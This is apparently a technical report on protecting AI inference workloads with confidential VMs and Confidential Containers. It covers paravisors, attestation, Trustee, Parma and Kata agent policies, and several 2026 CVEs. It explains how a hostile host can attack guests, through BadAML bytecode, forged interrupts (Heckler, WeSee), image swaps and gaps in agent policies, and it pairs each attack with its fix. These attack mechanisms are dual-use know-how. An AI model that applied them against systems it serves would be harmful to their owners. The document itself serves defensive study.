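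The two main open-source helpers differ in how much they do for the guest. OpenHCL is a paravisor, which provides a broad set of services and emulated devices. COCONUT-SVSM is a secure VM service module (SVSM), a smaller program that provides a few security services and leaves the rest to the guest.

*OpenHCL*, a Microsoft presentation by Oo, gives two reasons for building a paravisor instead of an SVSM. A paravisor can run guests that aren't fully enlightened, such as Windows and older Linux, and it can translate between device types. For example, a guest that supports only Hyper-V's virtual disks can use a modern NVMe drive.

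| | OpenHCL | COCONUT-SVSM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Run existing operating systems with few changes | Provide trusted services to adapted guests |
| Code | A Linux kernel with a Rust program on top | Rust, with a virtual TPM in C |
| Services | Virtual TPM, interrupts, serial port, device translation | Virtual TPM, with storage for firmware settings in development |
| Guests | Windows and Linux, including older versions | Enlightened guests only, with a paravisor mode planned |
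| Processors | SEV-SNP and TDX, with Arm support under way | SEV-SNP, with TDX support in progress in early 2025 |
| Use | In production on Azure | Not ready for production in July 2026 |

OpenHCL has a broader role, so the guest has to trust more code, including a second Linux kernel. Microsoft runs as much of OpenHCL as possible outside that kernel and writes most of it in Rust. COCONUT-SVSM has a narrower role, but its virtual TPM uses a standard implementation in C and the OpenSSL library. In early 2025, its developers were still planning to move such services out of its most privileged code, which would limit the damage from a memory error in the TPM.

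OpenHCL also doesn't entirely remove the need to adapt guests. Linux guests, for instance, have to mark the memory they share with the host. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, a guest has no standard way to find out which services a paravisor provides, so developers have to build that knowledge into the guest.

Microsoft is extending OpenHCL with Confidential VMBus, a feature that protects messages between guests and devices. Hyper-V guests normally exchange these messages through memory the host can read. With Confidential VMBus, the guest exchanges them with the paravisor through encrypted memory, and the paravisor communicates with the host or the device. So far this doesn't protect the larger buffers that hold disk and network data, because none of OpenHCL's device services supports encryption for them, so disks and network connections still need to be encrypted.

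Microsoft (2024) reported that more than 1.5 million Azure VMs had run with OpenHCL in one month. This is evidence that OpenHCL works at scale, but not much evidence about confidential computing, because Microsoft was then still planning to use it in future types of confidential VM. In 2026, Microsoft reported that OpenHCL's support for TDX was generally available on Azure, and that work with Intel had cut the performance overhead of confidential VMs from about 3 percent to 1 percent on processor- and memory-intensive tasks.

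COCONUT-SVSM is much less mature. Meyer (2026), in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, writes that it isn't ready for production and that cloud providers don't generally offer it. Meyer works at Edgeless Systems, which develops confidential computing software.

### A virtual TPM that forgets

COCONUT-SVSM's virtual TPM loses its contents whenever the VM shuts down. The software creates a new TPM with random starting values at every boot (Carvalho, Garzarella and Fanelli, 2024, *SVSM vTPM*). An attestation report from VMPL 0 identifies the new TPM's key, so a verifier can still trust the TPM's record of the current boot.

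A temporary TPM is enough for an inference server that proves its identity to a remote key server each time it starts. It doesn't suit a VM that unlocks its own disk with a key from the TPM, because that key is lost when the VM restarts. Firmware settings, such as the list of trusted boot signatures, have a similar problem.

Garzarella and Steffen (2025), in *Updates on Coconut SVSM*, propose keeping these data in an encrypted file on the host:

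1. The SVSM starts before the firmware and obtains an attestation report.
2. It sends the report to a remote server that the VM's owner trusts.
3. The server checks the report and returns the key to the file.
4. The SVSM decrypts the file, restores the TPM and the firmware settings, and starts the firmware.
5. The TPM releases the disk key only if its registers show that the expected software has started.

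The SVSM has no network software, so something else has to connect it to the server. A small program on the host could relay the messages, but the encrypted web connection would end on the host, so the key would need separate protection. A relay inside the guest avoids this but adds code that the owner must measure and trust.

The host could still supply an old copy of the file, which could undo a security update to the firmware settings. It could also start two VMs from the same file, giving both the same TPM identity. Garzarella and Steffen suggest using a boot counter to guard against old copies and allowing only one successful attestation per boot request to guard against duplicates. Both measures seem to depend on a trusted server keeping records, because the host can restore an earlier version of anything stored on its own disk.

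They demonstrated a persistent TPM in February 2025, and the KVM Forum talk *COCONUT SVSM* (2025) covered further progress that September. A Red Hat ticket from that autumn describes a proposed encrypted storage format as an important step toward a fully working virtual TPM, but the proposal was still under review. There is no clear evidence that persistent storage has since become a standard feature.

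### Who supplies and checks this layer

A paravisor can read everything the guest does, so the guest has to trust it as much as its own kernel. If the cloud provider supplies the paravisor, confidential computing removes less of the need to trust the provider than it was supposed to.

Scopelliti and colleagues tested SEV-SNP virtual machines on the three largest clouds in March 2024. All three offered ways to attest every stage up to the main file system, but customers could verify much less without trusting the provider.

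| Provider | Highest level without trusting the provider | What stopped the customer from going further |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 | The virtual TPM ran in the hypervisor |
| Google | 1 | The firmware was proprietary |
| Microsoft | 0 | The available hardware report was made at boot, so it could be an old one |

Microsoft's virtual TPM was better placed because it ran inside the confidential VM, but it was part of proprietary firmware that customers couldn't inspect. Amazon's ran outside the TEE, where a hostile hypervisor could falsify its records. These results are old, and Google had released a tool for checking its firmware by the time the study appeared, but the gaps ANSSI found in October 2025 suggest the problem persisted.

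The best answer to this problem is for the provider to publish its source code and a reproducible build process, which gives anyone who compiles the code exactly the same file. A customer can then review the code, build it, calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Scopelliti and colleagues did this successfully with Amazon's firmware, so it is practical at least for that layer.

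Publishing measurements without the code gives customers less assurance, because they can detect whether an outsider has replaced the software but still have to trust the provider's own version. An independent attestation service only moves that trust to another company.

Customers can read OpenHCL's open source code, but they can't confirm that their Azure VM is running it until Azure provides reproducible builds. Constellation's documentation counts Azure's closed firmware as part of Constellation's trusted computing base, and says this will change once Azure provides such builds based on OpenHCL.

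### BadAML

A guest with fully measured software can still run code from the host. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed this with ACPI, an interface that operating systems use to discover hardware and manage power. The host describes the VM's processors, memory and devices in ACPI tables and passes them to the guest during startup. The launch measurement doesn't cover these tables.

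Some of these tables contain small programs in a bytecode called AML, which the guest's kernel runs and allows to read and write any memory address. On a physical computer, AML comes from the manufacturer, but in a confidential VM it comes from the attacker. Memory encryption doesn't block these accesses, because the guest's own kernel makes them and the processor decrypts the data for the kernel.

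A malicious host can therefore change the guest's software and take complete control, which would expose a model's weights, its prompts and any keys the guest had received. The attestation report would look normal. Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on both Linux and Windows.

Turning ACPI off would stop the attack, but Meyer notes that the guest could then fail to recognize additional processors and PCI devices. Failing to recognize PCI devices would be a serious problem for a VM that needs a GPU.

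Measuring the tables preserves these functions but makes attestation harder, because the tables change with the VM's memory, processor count and devices. The verifier needs either a long list of acceptable values or software that can judge whether an unfamiliar table is safe. AMD recommends measuring or sanitizing the tables and lists COCONUT-SVSM as one option, but Meyer objects that customers can't yet use it in production.

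Takekoshi and colleagues instead propose a sandbox for AML. Before each memory access by AML, the kernel checks whether the page is private or shared with the host. AML can use shared pages, which it needs to control devices, but not private ones, which hold the guest's code and data. The host already controls the shared pages, so AML gives it no additional access.

The sandbox took 396 lines of C on Linux, and 361 lines plus a 5-byte patch on Windows. Takekoshi and colleagues tested it on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and it blocked the attack without interfering with legitimate AML. Each memory access by AML took 14.7 percent longer on Linux and 75.8 percent longer on Windows. These accesses are few and occur mostly at startup, so the sandbox should have no noticeable effect on inference.

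#### Fixes in Contrast and Linux

Contrast, a Kubernetes runtime from Edgeless Systems, was among the affected products. Edgeless Systems (2026) advised users on SEV-SNP on March 24 to upgrade to version 1.18.0, which adds a simplified version of the sandbox. All earlier versions are vulnerable on SEV-SNP. In the new version, AML reads of private pages return zero, and the kernel discards AML writes to them.

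The advisory lists TDX as unaffected because OVMF records the ACPI tables in a TDX runtime register. Takekoshi and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the hardware. Both accounts can be right, because the register only records which tables the host supplied. It provides no protection if the verifier ignores its value or accepts any value.

Contrast's developers also tried to validate the tables in the firmware. They gave up because the checks became complicated and because the host's instructions for assembling the tables could change their contents after the check. The sandbox works better because it checks each access when it happens.

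Restrictions on AML were proposed before the attack. Biesheuvel's *arm64/acpi* (2020) proposed limiting the memory that AML could reach on Arm processors. Foing's *ACPI*, a patch posted in April 2026, would add a similar guard for confidential VMs to the standard Linux kernel on SEV-SNP and TDX. The guard denies access to private pages and to any page whose status it can't determine.

Two months later, Foing's patch had no recorded reply or merge. Contrast was still maintaining its own patch at the end of July, and there is no sign that Foing's has since been accepted into Linux. A correct launch measurement doesn't rule out BadAML, so anyone running a standard kernel on SEV-SNP should ask the supplier about it specifically.

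### Forged interrupts and exceptions

The host can also attack a guest by choosing when to interrupt it. A kernel needs interrupts to share the processor among programs and respond to devices, and the hypervisor still delivers them. *Heckler* (2024) and *WeSee* (2024), both from ETH Zurich, exploit this with what the researchers call Ahoi attacks. These resemble the attacks that Sridhara and colleagues made on enclaves using false signals.

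The false system call that Gramine-TDX ignores is one example of a Heckler attack. In these attacks, the guest runs a legitimate handler when no event requires it, and the handler changes registers or other data that the interrupted program depends on. According to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, researchers used Heckler to bypass authentication on SEV-SNP and TDX.

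WeSee affects only SEV-SNP. It forges the exception the processor raises when a guest needs help from the hypervisor. The guest's handler for this exception copies data between protected memory and the host, so running it at the wrong moment can leak or change secrets. The researchers obtained the keys of encrypted network connections, disabled firewall rules and opened a command line with full privileges.

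AMD and Intel both attributed the problem to Linux, whose developers released patches and other mitigations. Intel's *Ahoi Attacks* (2024) confirms that a kernel update addresses Heckler on TDX and that WeSee doesn't affect TDX. Updating the guest's kernel is therefore essential, and the verifier should stop accepting measurements of the old kernel, or a malicious host could start the vulnerable version.

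AMD's processors also let a guest restrict which interrupts the hypervisor can inject, but SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that Linux didn't yet support these features. A paravisor can use them for a guest that doesn't support them, which may be why Microsoft said the attacks didn't affect Azure. *WeSee* argues for stronger hardware limits on the hypervisor, which would protect guests from this kind of attack without a separate patch for every handler.

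## How does a Kubernetes pod start inside a confidential VM?

Confidential Containers runs each pod in its own confidential VM to protect it from the host. It builds on Kata Containers, an open-source project originally meant to protect the host from the pod.

Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can break out of its container and take over the machine. Kata therefore puts each pod in a small VM with its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container reaches only that VM. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (Brasser, Jauernig and colleagues, 2022) explains that Kata treats the container as the threat and trusts the hypervisor.

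Confidential Containers keeps the VM but treats the host as the attacker. According to its *Design Overview*, the two main additions this required were support for downloading container images inside the guest and software for attestation. Kata downloads the images on the host and shares the files with the guest, which would let a hostile host read them.

The machine's operator still needs Kata's original protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50540* (2026) describes a flaw that let a pod's user choose which configuration file Kata loaded on the host and use it to run code there with full privileges. Kata's developers fixed the flaw in version 4.0.0.

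Brasser and colleagues built an early design of this kind on Kata and AMD's SEV. It ran each container in its own protected VM and added 5.77 percent overhead on a standard set of processor tests. A trusted VM on each machine attested the other VMs and gave them their keys. Confidential Containers uses a remote service called Trustee for this.

### From the pod request to the first token

Suppose a company wants to run an inference server with encrypted weights and one GPU on a cluster it doesn't trust.

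1. The company sends the control plane a pod specification with two additions. The first is a runtime class, which selects the software that will run the pod. In OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, the class is "kata-cc". The second is initdata, a small file with the agent policy, the rules for container images, and the address and certificate of Trustee.
2. Kubernetes picks a machine with TEE hardware. On the host, the kubelet passes the request to containerd, a program that manages containers, and containerd calls the Kata shim.
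3. The shim, also on the host, has the hypervisor start a confidential VM and attach the GPU. The hardware measures the VM's initial software. Later attestation reports will also include a hash of initdata.
4. In the guest, the kernel starts the guest agent and several helper programs.
5. The kubelet asks containerd to create the container. Normally containerd would now download the image. Here a host-side component, the Nydus snapshotter, redirects the request to image-rs, a program in the guest.
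6. If image-rs needs a secret, such as the key to an encrypted image, it asks the Confidential Data Hub, a helper in the guest. The attestation agent, another helper in the guest, proves the guest's state to Trustee, which then releases the secret.
7. In the guest, image-rs downloads the image from the registry, checks its signature if the rules require one, then decrypts and unpacks it.
8. On the host, the shim tells the guest agent to start the container. The agent does so if the agent policy allows it.
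9. The inference server requests the key to its weights from a web address that exists only inside the pod and leads to the Confidential Data Hub. It decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.
10. A user connects and sends a prompt. The cluster's entry point forwards the connection without decrypting it, a setting that OpenShift calls passthrough, and the server in the guest decrypts the prompt and produces the first token.

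The kubelet, containerd, the shim, the snapshotter and the hypervisor all run outside the TEE. They can stop the pod from starting, but they never need the weights, the prompt or any key.

The company also has to get passwords and access tokens into the pod without showing them to the cluster's administrators. It can use what Red Hat describes as "sealed secrets", which are ordinary Kubernetes Secrets that contain only the location of the real secret in Trustee. The guest replaces the location with the real secret after attestation. The Hugging Face token in vLLM's example could reach the server this way. In June 2026, Red Hat's product didn't yet support signatures on sealed secrets, so an administrator could probably change the location and give the pod the wrong secret.

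### What Trustee checks

Trustee has three parts. The key broker service receives the guest's evidence and passes it to the attestation service, which checks that the evidence came from genuine hardware and compares the measurements with known good values. The reference value provider stores those values.

The key broker gives a pod that passes attestation only the secrets that a separate policy allows for that kind of pod. An inference server, for example, might be allowed the key for its own weights but not the key for another team's.

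kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), from a company that tested this software on OpenShift with IBM Research, describes what happens if an administrator edits initdata to weaken the agent policy. The pod still starts, but its attestation report contains a different hash, so Trustee withholds the secrets. This protects a server that can't work without its weights. A server with public weights and no secrets would run normally under the weakened policy, so its users would have to check the attestation report themselves before sending prompts.

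The reference values need regular maintenance because every update to the firmware or the guest's kernel changes the measurements. kvant finds that most deployments spend more effort on these values than on writing policies. That effort makes it tempting to skip them. Red Hat's version of Trustee has a "permissive" profile for development, in which the key broker's policy allows all requests. Using this profile in production would remove most of the protection.

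Trustee also has to run somewhere that the cluster's operator can't control, because anyone who controls it can release the keys. kvant runs it in a protected environment on an IBM mainframe. This separation is sound, but the pod's owner has to trust IBM's hardware as well as AMD's or Intel's, so kvant overstates the security when it calls the result close to unbreakable. A company that rents a cluster could also run Trustee on its own premises.

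### The image gap

The hardware measures the guest before the container image arrives. Confidential Containers uses the same guest image for every workload, so an inference server and a malicious program can have identical launch measurements. Without a further check, the host could make a genuine guest download a malicious image, which would pass attestation and request the decryption key for the model weights from Trustee. Asad and colleagues call this the image gap and describe three ways to close it.

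- **Allowed hashes.** The guest's measured configuration lists the hashes of the images it may run, and the guest refuses all others. This gives the strongest guarantee, because attestation then establishes exactly which images are possible. Every new image requires a new configuration, which becomes impractical with many short-lived workloads.
- **A signing key.** The measured configuration contains the customer's public key, and the guest runs only images that the customer has signed. The configuration stays the same when the customer releases a new image. However, an old image with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the host could run that one instead.
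- **Encrypted images.** The customer encrypts the image, and the key service releases the key only to an approved guest. This hides the image's contents but doesn't establish which image is running.

Encryption can't replace the other two methods. According to the Confidential Containers guide to signed images, encrypted images provide neither authenticity nor integrity. A guest that can decrypt the right image might also accept an unencrypted malicious one.

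Hashes suit a company with one inference server that changes every few weeks. For a platform with many customers, signing keys are a better fit, and Asad and colleagues make them the default in that case. Encryption is worth adding when the image contains something valuable, such as proprietary code. Red Hat warns that the worker node can see the registry password, so a password-protected registry isn't enough to keep an image from the host.

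Image rules set in initdata apply to a single pod, so a customer can change them without rebuilding the guest image. Trustee then has to accept the new initdata hash.

OpenShift used to verify image signatures by default, and pods failed to start if their owners hadn't written a signature policy. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. New features and enhancements*, version 1.11 of its confidential container software turned verification off by default to reduce such errors. An owner who doesn't turn it on now gets a working pod whose image signature was never checked, which is worse than a pod that doesn't start.

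The guest image needs protection too, since it contains the programs that perform these checks. Edgeless Systems protects it with dm-verity in its Contrast product. In June 2026, Red Hat still listed integrity protection for the guest image as a planned improvement.

### What a VM for every pod costs

On an ordinary node, containers share downloaded image layers, so a second copy of an inference server can start without downloading the image again. A confidential pod can't rely on the host's copy, so each new pod downloads and unpacks its own.

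By default, the unpacked image also takes up the guest's memory. Red Hat's confidential VMs start with 2 gigabytes, so a container with a large image fails to start. The owner has to estimate the combined size of the image, the runtime and the application, then enter it separately for the hypervisor and the Kubernetes scheduler. Red Hat's example uses 48 gigabytes. NVIDIA lists temporary storage for image layers as a feature of its reference design, and this should reduce the memory needed.

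Packing a model's weights into the image makes each pod slower to start and increases its memory use. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes. Every new pod would need almost two minutes to download it over a 10-gigabit connection, and would then hold it in memory before copying it to the GPU. Keeping the weights on a separate encrypted disk avoids this.

Disks also need a different setup. Kubernetes normally has the worker node format a storage volume, mount it and pass the files to the container, which would let the host read everything on it. Red Hat's software instead passes the raw disk to the guest, where a helper encrypts it with Linux's standard disk encryption, using a key from Trustee.

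Every pod also carries its own kernel, guest agent and attestation software. Asad and colleagues put this overhead at a few hundred megabytes per pod. Microsoft's version reserved 2 gigabytes for the guest's operating system, so 50 pods would have used 100 gigabytes before running any application. Either amount would be minor for a large inference server but significant for a cluster with hundreds of small services.

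### Peer pods

Many companies run Kubernetes on rented VMs, where this design doesn't work. Most hardware can't start a confidential VM inside another VM, so Kata needs direct access to a physical machine.

Peer pods avoid the problem by creating the pod's VM outside the worker node. A program on the worker node, called the Cloud API Adaptor, replaces the hypervisor and asks the cloud provider to create a confidential VM. The worker node can then be an ordinary VM with no TEE hardware. Red Hat explains that the Kata shim sends its commands to the adaptor, which forwards them over the network to a small program in the pod's VM. That program passes them to the guest agent.

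The pod's owner can use confidential computing on managed clusters, but the pod starts more slowly and costs more to run. Creating a cloud VM adds tens of seconds to each launch, according to Asad and colleagues, and the provider bills for each VM. An operator can keep a pool of VMs ready, but has to pay for them while they are idle. The cloud's quotas and outages can also prevent a pod from starting.

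Peer pods also change whom the owner has to trust. On its own servers, a company can choose the guest's firmware, but a cloud's confidential VM may come with the provider's firmware or paravisor.

### Arca puts the TEE inside the container

*Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that Confidential Containers puts too much software in the TEE. Arca instead starts an ordinary container on the host and creates a TEE inside it for the sensitive program alone. On TDX and SEV, the container runs the QEMU hypervisor, which starts a small confidential VM. On SGX, Arca uses enclaves with Occlum.

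On TDX, Arca was faster than Confidential Containers at switching between tasks, making system calls and starting processes, and about as fast in some arithmetic and communication tests. On SEV, the two were nearly equal. Arca's SGX version accessed disk much more slowly than a program written with Intel's development kit, but it handled threads better.

Arca's security advantage is smaller than Lu and colleagues suggest. They describe its trusted computing base as the application alone, but on TDX and SEV its confidential VM still contains firmware, a Linux kernel and a startup file system. They also count containerd as trusted software in Confidential Containers, although that design keeps containerd on the untrusted host. Arca does separate containers that would otherwise share a pod's VM, but cooperating containers would have to encrypt their traffic to each other.

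Lu and colleagues ran no machine-learning workload and used no GPU, so their tests provide little evidence about inference. Their AMD processor, an EPYC 7401, supports only the original SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a host that alters memory. There is no evidence yet that the Arca prototype would run a language model faster or more safely.

### What is available in 2026

Kata 4.0.0 came out on July 22, 2026. *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime* (Vancsa, 2026) explains that the default host-side runtime is now written in Rust instead of Go. The Go runtime will remain until at least version 5.0.0, which the developers expect in early 2028. Vancsa says the Rust runtime uses less memory and starts faster, but gives no measurements. The Rust runtime has a built-in hypervisor, Dragonball, but pods with NVIDIA GPUs still need QEMU.

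Confidential Containers began in 2021 as a collaboration between Red Hat, Intel, IBM and others. In July 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, promoted the project from the foundation's entry level to "incubating" status. CNCF (2026) reports more than 150 active contributors and quotes a maintainer who calls the project production-ready. However, the project's roadmap still lists a stable, easy-to-deploy solution as a goal for the next two to six months, so a team that installs the open-source version should expect some difficulty.

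Microsoft's *Confidential Containers overview* set March 2026 as the end of the confidential containers preview on Azure Kubernetes Service, after which customers couldn't create new nodes for it. Microsoft's suggested replacements include Azure Red Hat OpenShift and Azure Container Instances, a service for running containers without managing a cluster. Microsoft (2025) announced general availability of confidential containers on Azure Red Hat OpenShift. They have been available on Azure Container Instances since 2023, according to Microsoft's *General availability* (2023).

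Red Hat also supports confidential containers on customers' own servers. It moved this support from preview to general availability with version 1.12 in April 2026, and did the same for confidential GPU workloads in version 1.13.

Google protects whole nodes instead of single pods. This protection also covers GPU workloads, but in Autopilot, where Google manages the nodes, the only supported GPU is the 80 GB H100 (Google Cloud, *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*).

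| Offering | What each confidential VM contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service | One pod | Preview, withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Confidential VMs on Azure Kubernetes Service | One node | Microsoft's suggested replacement |
| Azure Container Instances | A group of containers | Generally available since May 2023 |
| Azure Red Hat OpenShift | One pod | General availability announced in November 2025 |
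| Red Hat OpenShift on a customer's servers | One pod | Generally available since April 2026, later with GPUs |
| Confidential GKE Nodes | One node | Available, including with GPUs |

A company that wants a confidential VM for each pod on a managed Kubernetes service therefore has fewer choices than there are products. Of those in the table, Azure Red Hat OpenShift is the closest match.

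## What stops the host from giving the pod harmful commands?

The Kata shim runs on the host and sends commands to the guest agent inside the pod's TEE. These commands mount storage, copy in files, start containers and run programs in them. Kubernetes needs the commands to manage the pod, but a hostile host can misuse any of them. It could mount an altered copy of PyTorch, overwrite a configuration file, or open a shell in the inference server's container and read the weights. Memory encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the guest agent would carry out the commands from inside the TEE.

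Attesting the pod before releasing its keys isn't enough, because the host can still add containers after the verifier has checked the attestation report. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a host that starts the expected containers, lets them receive their secrets, and then adds a container that gives an attacker access.

One solution is to move the shim into the TEE, but then the cloud provider can no longer automate the containers. Brasser and colleagues' design accepts commands only from the container's owner, over an encrypted connection. This doesn't suit a service in which the provider issues the commands. If the owner is a bank, its customers also have to trust it to send only proper commands.

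### Parma's attested policy

Microsoft's Parma design is the basis of confidential containers on Azure Container Instances. The host still sends commands to the guest agent, but the agent executes only those that an attested policy allows.

1. The customer writes an execution policy that describes every permitted action, and computes its hash.
2. The host launches the confidential VM and puts the hash in the "host data" field of the attestation report. Nobody can change this field after launch.
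3. The host passes the full policy to the guest, which hashes it and compares the result with the field.
4. The guest agent consults the policy before acting on a command, and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.
5. A verifier checks the launch measurement, which covers the guest agent, and the policy's hash. It then releases the keys.

The host supplies both the hash and the policy, but the verifier would detect a wrong hash, and the guest would reject a policy that doesn't match the hash.

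Parma's policy controls 17 kinds of action, including mounting disks, creating containers, running extra programs, sending signals and reading logs. For a new container, it checks the start command, environment variables, working directory and mounts.

Image layers show how detailed these checks have to be. A container image is a stack of layers, and a file in a higher layer hides any file with the same name below it. The host downloads the image and presents each layer to the guest as a separate disk. The guest agent mounts a disk only if the root hash of its dm-verity tree appears in the policy.

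Parma checks the order of the layers as well as their hashes, because the host could stack layers with matching hashes in the wrong order. If one layer contains an old library and the next replaces it with a patched version, swapping them would bring the old one back. Parma also records what the agent has mounted where, so the host can't mount a second disk over the first. For temporary files, the policy requires an encrypted disk whose key exists only in the guest's protected memory.

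In Parma, the guest checks every layer, so the host can keep downloaded layers and reuse them for the next pod. The host can't do this in Confidential Containers. But Parma also lets the host read the image, so secret weights have to be stored separately.

Johnson and colleagues describe the policy as the basis for an inductive proof about all of the pod's future states. The verifier knows the starting state from the attestation report. Every later command must pass the policy, and no permitted command breaks confidentiality or integrity, so no sequence of permitted commands can break them either. A verifier can therefore rely on a report made at launch.

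The argument is sound only if the agent checks every command and the policy permits no harmful ones. Johnson and colleagues say they designed the checks carefully, but they don't prove either condition formally.

Parma's policy reduced performance by about 1 percent or less in each of three sets of tests on an AMD EPYC server, probably because the agent checks the policy only when the host sends a command. SEV-SNP itself reduced performance by 13 percent on average in the SPEC2017 processor tests, 18 percent for the Redis database and 26 percent for NVIDIA's Triton inference server. Johnson and colleagues summarize the total overhead as 0 to 26 percent, although one SPEC2017 program slowed by 38 percent.

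The Triton test used an unmodified Triton container and a helper container that obtained the model's key after attestation. Johnson and colleagues list no GPU in the test machine, so the 26 percent figure probably doesn't apply to servers that run their models on GPUs.

### Agent policies in Kata

Confidential Containers uses the same approach. The hash of initdata, which contains the agent policy, goes into SEV-SNP's host data field or its TDX equivalent. On platforms that rely on a virtual TPM, the attestation agent records the hash in a TPM register after launch.

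Developers write the policy in Rego, a language for access rules. This shortened example, adapted from Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, allows one image and one command:

```
package agent_policy

default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
    some s in input.storages
    s.source == "registry.example/server@sha256:9c1f..."
}

ExecProcessRequest if {
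    concat(" ", input.process.Args) == "uname -r"
}
```

The two "default" lines block both kinds of request unless a rule below allows the request. A working policy also has to permit routine commands, such as starting a container the agent has already created.

| Request from the host | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a container from the listed image | Allowed | The image's hash matches |
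| Create a container from another image | Refused | No rule allows it |
| Use kubectl exec to run "uname -r", which prints the kernel version | Allowed | The whole command line matches |
| Use kubectl exec to open a shell | Refused | No rule allows it |

*Custom initdata*, an OpenShift tutorial from Confidential DevHub, demonstrates the last case. An attempt to open a shell in a fraud-detection pod fails, and the error shows that the policy blocked the request.

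Confidential Containers has a quite loose rule for new containers in its original example, which it presents as restrictive. The rule requires only one storage item in the request to have the right source. It ignores any other storage items, the start command and the environment variables.

The genpolicy tool writes much stricter policies from a pod's specification. Contrast generates its policies in a similar way, as Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains. For each container, Contrast's tool records the image's hash and derives the permitted arguments and environment variables from the image and the specification. The owner must run the tool on a trusted machine, since anyone who can alter its input can weaken the policy.

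A pod with the correct policy runs exactly the specified command and image. The host can't add environment variables, start extra processes or send data to a container's standard input. However, Edgeless Systems lists three gaps:

- The host can start containers in any order, or leave some out.
- The host can omit environment variables that should be there.
- The policy doesn't check the contents of volumes other than the container's root file system. These include the configuration files and secrets that Kubernetes mounts.

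The second gap could matter for an inference server that logs prompts unless a variable turns logging off, because the host could leave the variable out. Such a server should either refuse to start without the variable or keep logging off by default.

#### Permissive defaults

A policy protects a pod only if its owner replaces the permissive default. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Deploying confidential containers on Azure* warns against using the default in production and says owners must at least disable exec. Yet the sample policy in the same chapter allows 35 of the 36 commands it lists, including exec. It also lets the host replace the policy, which would remove every other restriction without changing the hash recorded at startup.

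A Red Hat documentation ticket recommends refusing at least three commands: exec, reading a container's output and replacing the policy. The sample refuses only reading output. Refusing all three wouldn't be enough by itself, because the host could still create a container. If the owner hasn't turned on image signature verification, that container could come from any image.

### Flaws that got past the policy

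The four flaws below, disclosed in 2026, show how a pod can have the right policy and still be open to attack. Three expose the guest to the host, and the fourth exposes the host to whoever creates a pod.

| Flaw | Attacker | Possible damage | Fixed in Kata version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41326 | Host | Overwriting programs in the guest and stealing data | 3.29.0 |
| CVE-2026-64676 | Host | Slowing or disrupting the pod | 4.0.0 |
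| CVE-2026-77176 | Host | Exposing secrets or supplying false files | 4.1.0, according to the August advisory |
| CVE-2026-44210 | Pod's creator | Reading and changing any file on the host | 3.31.0 |

**CVE-2026-41326** is a flaw in how the policy checked file copies, which Kubernetes needs to deliver configuration files and access tokens. The policy allowed copies only into a shared directory, but it checked just the path in the request and ignored symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. A copy addressed to the shared directory could therefore end up elsewhere in the guest.

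In *CVE-2026-41326*, Solar Designer (2026) published the developers' patch on a security mailing list. Under the patch's rules, links can't sit at the top level of the shared directory, must use relative paths and can't point to a parent directory. These rules block some unusual mounts, but ordinary Kubernetes configuration files and secrets should still work.

The patch changes both the guest agent and the rules that genpolicy writes. An old policy seems to remain vulnerable even with the new agent, because it checks only the path. Owners therefore have to upgrade Kata and generate new policies, and their verifiers should stop accepting the old hashes.

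Contrast had the same flaw, which the security company Mondoo says effectively allowed a full takeover of the guest. Version 1.19.1 fixed it, and users who couldn't upgrade could add the missing check to their own policies.

**CVE-2026-64676** came from two memory-management commands that the agent never checked against the policy. According to *CVE-2026-64676 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the host could use them even if the policy blocked every command. It could use them to make the guest move memory to disk or discard cached data, but not to reveal secrets or run code. The practical harm is small because the feature is off by default and a host can slow down a pod in other ways.

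The cause is more worrying than the effect. In the code that the file-copying patch changes, the function that handles the command also calls the policy check. If developers have to add this call for each command, they can forget it for a new one. Checking every command in one place before any handler runs would be safer.

**CVE-2026-77176** was a flaw in genpolicy's policies, which didn't properly check the mounts and storage in a request to create a container. According to the primary advisory, Huber's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026), a malicious host could mount container file systems over sensitive locations or supply its own content. The fix's title suggests that the rules failed to distinguish storage for downloaded images from ordinary mounts. MITRE's *Kata-containers* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and credits Adam Korcz with reporting it.

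In all three cases, the attestation report could be correct. The hardware had measured the right guest and the right policy, but the policy check missed what a command could do. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, an unsound step followed a sound starting state. Kata's developers originally designed these commands for a trusted host and gave them broad powers, so whoever writes a policy has to anticipate every way of combining those powers and can easily miss one.

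Some commands are hard to restrict because their legitimate use is so open-ended. An earlier flaw in Contrast involved images that declare a directory for a program's data. Corgea's *Contrast vulnerability allows arbitrary host data Injection into container VOLUME mount points* explains that the container standard doesn't specify what such a directory should initially contain. The host must therefore be able to send arbitrary data there. Replacing such commands with narrower ones would probably improve security more than adding rules.

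#### Attacks on the host

**CVE-2026-44210** exposed the host, rather than the pod, to attack. Kata let a pod's creator use annotations in the pod's specification to set options for virtiofsd, the host program that shares files with the guest. NVD's *CVE-2026-44210 Detail* explains that this could expose the host's entire file system to the guest. Combined with another annotation, these options let the creator read and change any file on the host. Both annotations worked by default.

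An agent policy can't prevent this, because it only restricts what the host can do to the guest. The operator has to restrict what a pod's specification can make the host do. The configuration-file flaw that INCIBE described, CVE-2026-50540, also came from an annotation. As a temporary workaround, the developers advised having the cluster reject any pod that used the annotation (Openwall, 2026).

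### Updates and debugging

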